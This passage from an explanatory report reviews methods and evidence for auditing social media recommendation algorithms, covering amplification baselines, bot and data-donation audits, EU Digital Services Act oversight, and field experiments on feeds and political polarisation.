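| Automated accounts | What the platform shows to accounts with a known history | Real people's tastes and choices | The accounts behave like no real user |
| Browser extensions | What volunteers see on their computers | Usually, what they see in phone apps | Volunteers differ from other users |
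| Donated data | Volunteers' own records, often covering years | Usually, items they were offered but ignored | Blaming the algorithm for users' choices |
| Published code | Rules for selecting and ordering posts | Training data and users' histories | Assuming the live system matches the code |

"Sock puppets" are bots that pose as users. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 of them to imitate TikTok users aged 22 to 25. In a pilot, the bots passively watched many left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, but this wasn't enough to make their feeds clearly political. Researchers who stopped there might have concluded that TikTok doesn't personalise political content, but the pilot left out liking, searching and following, which real users also do. The researchers therefore checked whether each trained bot's feed reflected its assigned leaning.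 They also had to keep the check itself from affecting the results, because TikTok plays videos as they load and may treat this as a sign of interest.

They collected about 60 recommended videos per bot, or 1,500 in total. All the videos shown to one bot depend on the same history, so they aren't independent observations. If the correlation between videos shown to the same bot were 0.1, the formula for clusters of users would give 1,500/(1 + 59 × 0.1), or about 217 independent observations. The results of bot audits also go out of date quickly. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites an earlier study that found TikTok audits hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time.

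Browser extensions record the feeds of real people, as in the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, so researchers don't have to guess how users behave. But people who install a research extension may be unusually interested in politics or relaxed about privacy.

Donated data can cover a much longer period. People in the EU can ask a platform for a copy of their data and pass it on to researchers. But a viewing history typically lists only the videos someone watched, not the others on the page. If it contains increasingly extreme videos, the platform may have promoted them or the user may have searched for them.

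Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, point out that a recommendation depends on the algorithm, the data it was trained on and the individual user's information. Published code describes only the algorithm. The code that Twitter published in 2023 showed the weights for replies and likes, but not how often those weights put an angry post at the top of someone's feed.

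### Amplification depends on the baseline

Many audits ask whether an algorithm amplifies some group, such as a political party. Amplification is the group's reach under the algorithm relative to its reach under a stated baseline:

amplification = reach under the algorithm / reach under the baseline − 1

The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. Suppose the accounts a woman follows publish 200 posts in a day, 20 of them by politicians from party A and 20 by politicians from party B. She reads 50 posts. Party B posts mostly in the evening, just before she opens the app, so a chronological feed would show her more of its posts. Here the number of posts she sees stands in for reach:

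| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the algorithmic feed | 6 | 8 |
| Posts in a chronological feed | 4 | 8 |
| Posts expected in a random selection | 5 | 5 |
| Amplification relative to the chronological feed | +50% | 0% |
| Amplification relative to the random selection | +20% | +60% |

The choice of baseline can change which party a platform appears to favour. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithm with a chronological feed, while *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* compared the tweets that appeared on volunteers' screens with all the tweets their friends had published. Neither baseline is neutral, because both give someone who posts 20 times a day more exposure than someone who posts twice, and a chronological feed also rewards people who post at the right time.

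The measured effect also depends on which posts an audit includes. Milli and colleagues found that anger was amplified by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets alone.

### Twitter's chronological holdout

The largest study of political amplification was done inside a platform, Twitter. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) compared this group with a sample of users who had the personalised feed. The chronological group had nearly two million daily active accounts. The researchers measured how many people in each group saw tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it was visible for half a second.

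In six of the seven countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the UK, amplification was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, which contradicts a common belief about such algorithms.

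Part of this amplification may arise because people with the personalised feed read more posts. According to the industry workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarised, users with the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day, so users with the personalised feed saw about 61% more (1/0.62 = 1.61). If a party's reach rises in line with the number of posts people read, a fairer baseline is 61% amplification, not zero. Relative to that baseline, the Canadian Liberals' reach would be about 11% lower and the Conservatives' about 66% higher. This correction is rough, because reach counts people instead of posts and the two figures may cover different periods. The gap between the parties remains after the correction, but the Liberals no longer appear to gain from the algorithm's choices.

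Huszár and colleagues also calculated amplification for individual politicians, which ranged from below zero to 400%, and found no statistically significant link with party. Parties can still differ in amplification as groups, because their politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and each politician reaches 10 people on the chronological feed and 20 on the personalised one, an individual amplification of 100%. On the chronological feed, no one sees both politicians from the same party, so each party reaches 20 people. If the algorithm shows both of party A's politicians to the same 20 people, the party's reach doesn't grow. If it shows party B's politicians to different people, the party reaches 40, an amplification of 100%.

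The party figure is more useful for finding out which side more voters hear from, and the individual figure for finding out whether the algorithm treats a politician differently because of party. Outside audits face the same choice. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites an analysis of videos about Israel and Gaza in which pro-Palestinian videos had nearly five times as many views on average, but a lower median. A few very popular videos can raise the average this way while having little effect on the median.

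The Twitter study doesn't show why the right gained more. *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?*, from the New York University research centre CSMaP, suggests that users who reply to politicians to mock them may be helping to spread their tweets. That would fit an algorithm that promotes tweets that get replies, but it remains a hypothesis.

The holdout was also subject to interference, because people on the chronological feed saw tweets that their friends had found through the algorithm and shared. Huszár and colleagues therefore think the true effects were probably larger. Twitter has since changed owners and algorithms, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

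### Bots that copy real users

To separate a recommendation algorithm's effect from a user's own taste, an auditor has to change one thing and hold the rest constant. If a bot blindly follows recommendations and ends up with partisan videos, that doesn't show that the algorithm made anyone's viewing more partisan, because a real user with the same history might have chosen even more partisan videos. Akpinar and colleagues similarly point out that a narrow feed may reflect the taste of someone who watches only dog videos even when the platform suggests others.

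Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used the viewing histories of real Americans, recorded on desktop computers from October 2021 to December 2022. They selected 125 histories of 120 videos each, of which 32 were almost entirely centrist and 93 included substantial far-right viewing. Histories with substantial far-right viewing made up only about 1% of the full sample, so a random selection would have contained too few to study.

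For each history, the experiment had two phases:

1. Four bots watched the user's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them.
2. One bot continued with the user's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

The researchers scored each video from left to right by the political leaning of its channel. They then took the average score for the bot that copied the user and subtracted the average for a bot that followed recommendations. Suppose the user's own videos average 0.20 and the recommended ones 0.08, where 0 is neutral and higher scores are further right. An audit with only the bot that followed recommendations would report a right-wing bias, but comparing the two bots shows that following the algorithm moved this viewer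 0.12 towards the centre.

On average, following recommendations led to less partisan viewing. The difference was small for centrist users and grew with the amount of far-right content in the viewing history. Each far-right video in the first phase added 0.002 to 0.003 to the difference, so 30 would add 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation of all video scores. The homepage had a stronger moderating effect than the sidebar. The difference didn't change significantly over the 60 steps, so the bots showed no sign of moving towards ever more extreme videos. Results for far-left viewers were similar.

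A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube responds when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right user's history and then switched to a centrist user's. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar was indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage also became more moderate, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos first, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar didn't.

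One objection is that bots, unlike people, don't form beliefs from what they watch. A person who watches 60 videos claiming that an election was stolen may come to believe it and start searching for more. The bots can measure what YouTube offers at each step but not how the offers affect someone's beliefs. YouTube's earlier recommendations may also have shaped the real user's tastes, so the user's path doesn't reflect taste alone. If a recommendation in 2020 introduced someone to a far-right channel, and that person now visits it without prompting, the method counts those visits as the user's own preference.

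The bots also chose videos by simple rules. If a sidebar has 29 moderate videos and one extreme one, a bot choosing at random will almost always pick a moderate one, but a committed partisan may pick the extreme one every time. The recommendations could then be moderate on average and still supply much of what partisans watch.

The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that YouTube pushes passive viewers towards extremism, but weaker evidence about how people come to want extreme content. It covers only desktop viewing in early 2023. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not test whether the older system was worse. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how YouTube responded.

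### Risk assessments and audits under EU law

Regulators can demand information that outside researchers can't collect. The EU's Digital Services Act has special rules for platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU population, about 45 million people, use each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Besides publishing moderation reports, these companies have to:

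- assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the effects of their algorithms on civic discourse, elections, public health and children
- take steps to reduce those risks
- pay for an independent audit
- give researchers access to data
- offer at least one recommender system that isn't based on profiling the user.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

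Nineteen services were audited in 2024, and nearly all the reports included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. But auditors check whether a company meets its legal duties, not how it affects society. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that neither the risk assessments nor the audits establish whether companies are keeping users safe. A negative audit also doesn't always change a company's behaviour. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site this year, and its auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

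The risk assessments contain very little measurement of civic discourse. Liberties and EPD, which campaign for civil liberties and democracy, reviewed the reports published in November 2025 for Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X in *From First to Second Iteration* (2026). They found no measures of exposure diversity, no amplification rates for civic content and no indicators of polarisation. The companies listed many steps they had taken but gave no baselines or outcomes to show whether they worked. The companies mostly blamed risks on "bad actors", such as foreign governments spreading disinformation, and paid much less attention to their own ranking. The review's grades for each company are judgments, but anyone can easily check that the figures are missing.

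The reports for 2026 have been appearing since late November, and some are still missing. Scott and Jahangir identify four topics that recur in the filings of 12 services: EU guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. Some reports include large numbers that are hard to interpret. For example, TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it's unclear what share of all AI-generated videos this was.

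Regulators haven't yet filled the gap. In November 2025, the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, published its first overview of systemic risks. The overview included algorithmic amplification among the risks to civic discourse (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*), but it set no standard for what companies should measure. It mainly recapped what companies and outside groups had already published, according to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*.

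The Commission's own investigations have gone further, although not on polarisation. In November 2026, it told TikTok to change its feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" that could expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026)). On 3 December, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk from scam adverts. It found that millions of these adverts had received billions of impressions in the EU (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Meta can still contest the finding.

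### Access to platform data

The Act gives researchers two routes to data. One covers public data, such as posts and their view counts. X was the first major test of this route. The Commission found that X had used restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight quotas, and had blocked researchers from collecting public posts automatically. It also rejected the narrow definition of "systemic risk" that X had argued for. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, platforms may not use prices to restrict research, exclude researchers because of their location or affiliation, or ban automated collection by contract. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave it six months, until January 2027, to carry it out (Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026)).

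The other route covers internal data, such as records of what the algorithm showed to whom. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and passes approved requests to the platform. The platform can then provide the data or propose a change to the request, as *Regulating pressing systemic risks* explains. This route opened in October 2025. By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests but none had received any data, according to a Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). The official said the process was improving.

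*If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes one team's early request for TikTok data. The team applied on the day the application portal opened and waited almost four months for an answer. The Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven points, including proof of the team's status as researchers, its independence from commercial interests and its data security. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience alone probably doesn't explain the rejection.

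Even successful applicants may not get the data they need. The Act doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Viewing histories deserve protection because they can reveal a person's health or politics. But like prevalence figures, averages alone would hide how views of extreme videos are distributed across users.

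Even complete records would not provide a baseline. To repeat the Twitter study, researchers would need a randomly chosen group of people without the personalised algorithm, and only a platform can maintain one for years. The Act provides a partial substitute, because auditors can randomly assign bots to a platform's ordinary feed or to the version without profiling. But that version doesn't have to be chronological. If one platform fills it with the newest posts and another with the most popular, their amplification figures won't be comparable because the baselines will differ.

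## Field experiments on feeds and polarisation

Bots can record what a feed offers but can't show whether it makes people dislike each other. To find that out, researchers randomly assign real users to different versions of the feed and then survey them. They have run several large experiments of this kind since 2020, mostly in the United States.

### Affective and issue polarisation

Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, distinguish two kinds of polarisation. Issue polarisation, which they call ideological polarisation, is the distance between people's positions on policies. Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other.

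Opinions and polarisation can change independently. Suppose the supporters of two parties average 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale of views on immigration. If a feed moves everyone one point to the right, opinions have changed a great deal, but the parties are still two points apart. If the supporters instead spend a year insulting each other, affective polarisation may rise while the averages stay at 3 and 5.

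The usual measure of affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The score is the difference between the two ratings. If a Democrat rates Democrats 78 and Republicans 36, her score is 42, close to the average of 40 that Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report for the American participants in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. If she later answers 76 and 37, her score falls to 39, but two of the three points come from her lower rating of Democrats. Some studies report only the rating of the other side, and by that measure she improved by one point instead of three.

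### Meta's 2020 election studies

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on several experiments. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where one of the lead academics works, those lead academics had the final say over the papers and Meta could not censor the findings. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes a third experiment, which removed political adverts.

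| Change to the feed | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | about 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | three months |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | three months |
| No political adverts | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram | six weeks |

None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation, and neither did a fourth, which removed reshared posts.

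The like-minded study changed people's feeds less than it may seem. Like-minded sources supplied 36% of the content in the treatment group's feeds, compared with 54% in the control group's, but most of what replaced it came from sources with no clear leaning rather than from the other side. Political posts also made up only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw.

Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The thermometer gap in the Challenge had a standard deviation of 35 points, so 0.12 standard deviations would be about four points. Affective polarisation in the US has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, so the study could have missed an effect equal to almost seven years of growth.

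The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* estimates an even smaller effect from the feed changes, under 0.03 standard deviations, but argues that the experiments were too small to test whether social media contributed substantially to the national rise in polarisation. It estimates that rise at 1.1 standard deviations. An effect of 0.03 repeated every six weeks would add up to 1.1 in less than five years. Real effects probably don't accumulate so steadily, but a short experiment can't show whether they do. The institute also sees other reasons to doubt that social media is to blame.

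### The ranking changes during the study

Meta also changed the control group's feed while the chronological experiment was running. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

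This matters most for one of the study's other findings, that the ranked feed contained 41% less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed. Using a different Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during roughly the same period. If the emergency changes caused that whole fall, the ordinary ranked feed would have contained only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (1 − 0.59/0.76). This is a rough correction, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the periods don't match exactly.

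The effect on the polarisation result is harder to judge. The study compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm, so it doesn't show how a chronological feed compares with the normal algorithm. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. This problem affects the like-minded study less, because both of its groups had a ranked feed.

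Ludwig and colleagues also point out that the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content, which may have cancelled out any benefit from less political filtering. An experiment that changes many things at once can find no effect even if some of the changes matter.

### Slanted recommendations on test sites

Researchers can isolate the effect of slanted recommendations by building their own site and changing only the political slant. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using real videos on a site that looked like YouTube. In four experiments on two political issues, nearly 9,000 people chose videos from either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on people's policy attitudes.

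Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who claim that recommendation algorithms polarise people. That seems fair when the claim is that a few videos can radicalise the average viewer. But they acknowledge that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups, and that academic experiments are often too small to detect modest effects.

Ludwig and colleagues gave 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the US news articles about migration, chosen either at random or by a recommender. A recommender that favoured articles matching the user's politics made politically moderate users more polarised on the issue in both countries, though not more hostile. In Germany, a balanced recommender reduced affective polarisation among moderates but increased it among people with extreme views. An average over all users could hide effects like these.

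### Moving hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted hostile posts directly. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

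The extension left the feeds alone for three days and changed them for the next seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. These are the differences from each experiment's control group:

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
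| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The results for warmth after the experiment are only just statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the first group. Two separate experiments moved people in opposite directions, as predicted, which is more convincing. The version published in *Science* in 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports no detectable difference between the parties.

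A likely reason this experiment found an effect when Meta's did not is that it changed participants' exposure to political content more. Politics and social issues made up 32% of the posts they saw, and the researchers excluded people for whom that share was below 5%. We don't know whether the effect lasts, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. The changes in anger and sadness had already disappeared by then.

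### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm that X itself was using. X lets people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. In summer 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stick to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Because assignment was random within both groups, the study contains two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, it measures the effect of switching the algorithm on. Among the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed, it measures the effect of switching it off. The effects are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that are significant at the 5% level:

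| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All political opinions combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

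Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked feed moved people's opinions to the right. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The sample for this comparison was three times as large, so a lack of data does not explain this result. The reported significance level implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 for all opinions combined, which excludes a reversal of 0.12.

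Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts only 3% more likely. Posts by political activists were 27% more likely to appear, while those by news organisations were 58% less likely. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. If these people had switched the algorithm off again, about 24% of the posts they saw would have come from conservative accounts, up from about 15%. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may already follow many such accounts, and switching the algorithm off doesn't unfollow them.

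The two groups also differ in ways that could explain the asymmetry. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a degree and used X more for news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't change the results. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in other ways, such as wanting more control, and may react differently to the same posts. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

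The study also has some common weaknesses. About 15% of participants said they hadn't mostly kept to their assigned feed, which probably made the measured effects smaller. Of those who completed the first survey, 18% didn't complete the last, though the rate was almost the same in both groups. The researchers based the sample size on their budget rather than a power calculation. However, they combined all the opinion questions into one index, which makes it less likely that they found an effect only because they tested many outcomes.

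### What the asymmetry means for earlier null results

Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off for people who had mostly used it for years. Their null result could mean that the algorithm had never affected political attitudes, or that it had and three months without it weren't enough to undo the effect. The second explanation was easy to overlook before the X experiment.

The null result is still good evidence about what would happen in the first few months if a platform switched existing users to a chronological feed. It is much weaker evidence about how the algorithm had already shaped those users. A better test of that would assign people to a feed when they join a platform.

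Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, since leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. But people who leave Facebook also lose their groups, their friends' photos and everything else on the platform, so the result is only weak evidence about the algorithm's effect.

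The asymmetry shouldn't be used to explain every null result, because it appeared only in opinions. Affective polarisation stayed the same whether the algorithm was switched on or off. By a rough calculation, the X experiment rules out a rise of more than about 0.03 standard deviations in the combined index of partisanship and affective polarisation after the algorithm was switched on. It therefore provides no evidence that the Meta studies missed an effect of this kind. The asymmetry is also a weaker explanation for the like-minded study, which demoted posts from accounts people already followed.

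The results on X are compatible with those of Piccardi and colleagues. A chronological feed also contains hostile posts, so switching between it and the algorithmic feed changes a person's exposure to such posts much less than removing nine in ten of them does.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether new algorithms could do better than either of X's feeds. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups. They selected three through a competition and added two of their own.

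Participants installed a Chrome extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first posts, usually about 50, to the researchers' server, which returned a new version. The control group's posts also went through the server but were returned unchanged, so both groups had the same delay. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people in the main sample.

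The polarisation index combined the thermometer with a question about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. A second index covered experiences on the three platforms, such as whether people had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. Both indices are measured in standard deviations, and asterisks again mark significance at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Polarisation | Minutes a day on X | Experience |
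|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show qualities such as compassion or curiosity | −0.015 | +0.15 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | +0.48* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with some that contradict party stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.36* | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with some that a language model expects both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.51* | −0.010 |
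| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | +0.19 | −0.068* |
| All five | | −0.027* | +0.32* | −0.038* |

Taken together, the rankers reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap fell by about 1.5 points, from an average of 40. People felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, although neither change was significant by itself. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rankers had no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news, even in the case of the ranker that added news.

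Participants reported worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that news is often upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that Challenging Stereotypes may have removed posts people valued.

The paper reports that, overall, the five rankers increased time spent on X by 0.32 minutes a day and reduced it by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. However, their separate effects on X average only 0.13 minutes, and the totals for all three platforms are almost identical to the paper's figures for the two Bridging rankers alone. The other three rankers started about a month later, and the statistical model compares people only with others who have the same start date, so these three probably didn't contribute to the totals. It is safer to conclude that the Bridging rankers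 raised time on X and that Diverse Approval lowered it.

Stray and colleagues have good evidence that a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. With the second ranker, people spent an extra 0.48 minutes a day on X in the browser, a rise of about 16% from a base of only about three minutes.

### How many people such a study needs

Effects this small require very large experiments. With the customary error rates, the number of people needed in each group is

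n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.027, this gives 15.68/0.000729, or about 21,500 people per group.

A survey before the experiment reduces this number considerably. Most of the variation in people's answers comes from lasting differences between them, such as how partisan they are, and a baseline survey lets researchers subtract much of it. If the baseline and later answers have a correlation of r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 0.19, so about 4,100 people per group are enough. With a correlation of 0.7, the study would still need about 11,000 per group.

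The Challenge had about 2,700 people in the control group and 1,300 to 1,450 with each ranker, and about half of them answered a later survey. Judging by the reported margins of error, a ranker with a true effect of 0.027 had only about a one in three chance of a significant result. Two of the five rankers reached significance, roughly as expected if all five had that effect. The table is therefore not good evidence that Add News reduces polarisation more than Diverse Approval does.

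The true effect may be a little larger than 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap fell by 0.042 of its own standard deviation (1.48/35.07), and the gap in comfort with friends fell by 0.034. An index that averages these two measures must fall by at least 0.034 if it is expressed in its own standard deviations, so the published 0.027 probably uses a different unit. Detecting an effect of 0.04 would require about 9,800 people per group, or 1,900 with the better baseline survey.

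### Objections to the Challenge

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed the first survey. The survey before the election received 5,700 responses, and the last one, in January, received 3,739. The early dropouts limit whom the results apply to, but they can't have biased the comparison much, because everyone had an unchanged feed for at least the first two weeks. The later dropouts are more worrying, but Stray and colleagues report that people with and without a new ranker completed the later surveys at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.3 percentage points, and that the same kinds of people did so in both groups. This is reassuring, although they could only compare characteristics they had recorded.

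Dropout also reduced how much the study could show about longer exposure. About 60% of the later responses came from the survey before the election, when three of the rankers had been running for about a month on X and Reddit and for only one or two weeks on Facebook. Stray and colleagues argue that the effects had probably settled by the end, because users typically adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. That estimate comes from industry experience with platform use, and political feelings may change more slowly.

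The extension worked only on computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants had to do at least 30% of their browsing on a computer, and their phone feeds stayed the same. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform changed feeds on both computers and phones. They may be right, but the same reasoning suggests that people's experiences would get worse too.

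It is also unclear whether the rankers work on every platform. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the experiment, polarisation fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not significant. This group was about half the size of the full sample, so the estimate is compatible with either no effect or the full 0.027.

Pooling five rankers makes the main result hard to interpret, since no platform would use all five. The researchers had announced this analysis in advance, and it tests whether informed changes to a feed can reduce polarisation at all. But testing ten main outcomes, also announced in advance, raises the chance of a false positive. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The decline in people's experience of social media would meet that threshold, but the fall in polarisation, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not. The evidence that the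 rankers made social media less pleasant is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarisation.

All of these political outcomes are self-reported, and people who guess a study's purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want. This was probably a minor problem in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, where 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Participants in the Challenge knew that their feeds might change but not which ranker they had. If they had simply been trying to please the researchers, they might also have reported more empathy and better experiences, but they did not.

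The timing is harder to defend because the later surveys took place in the week before a presidential election and just before the inauguration. Feeds may contain more hostility than usual at such times, which would make removing that hostility more effective, or the campaign may outweigh any effect of the feed. The rankers kept running after the election, but there was no survey in a quieter period to help distinguish between these possibilities. Repeating the study in another year or country would help.

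Finally, the effect is small, though Stray and colleagues reply that 1.5 points on the thermometer would reverse about two and a half years of growth in American polarisation. Other attempts to reduce polarisation have an average effect of 5.4 points, but most are one-off exercises whose effects may fade, whereas a platform can change everyone's feed permanently. Stray and colleagues also expect network effects and changes in what creators post to strengthen the result.

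The comparison with annual growth makes the effect sound larger than it is. The effect was a single fall from about 40 points to 39, which wouldn't recur every year. The 95% interval for the thermometer gap also runs from a fall of 3 points to no change. Still, changing a ranking formula costs a platform little, so even a small benefit could be worthwhile if it doesn't worsen users' experience. Of the five rankers, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" seems the best candidate for a larger test, because it reduced polarisation and raised time on X without a detectable decline in people's experiences.
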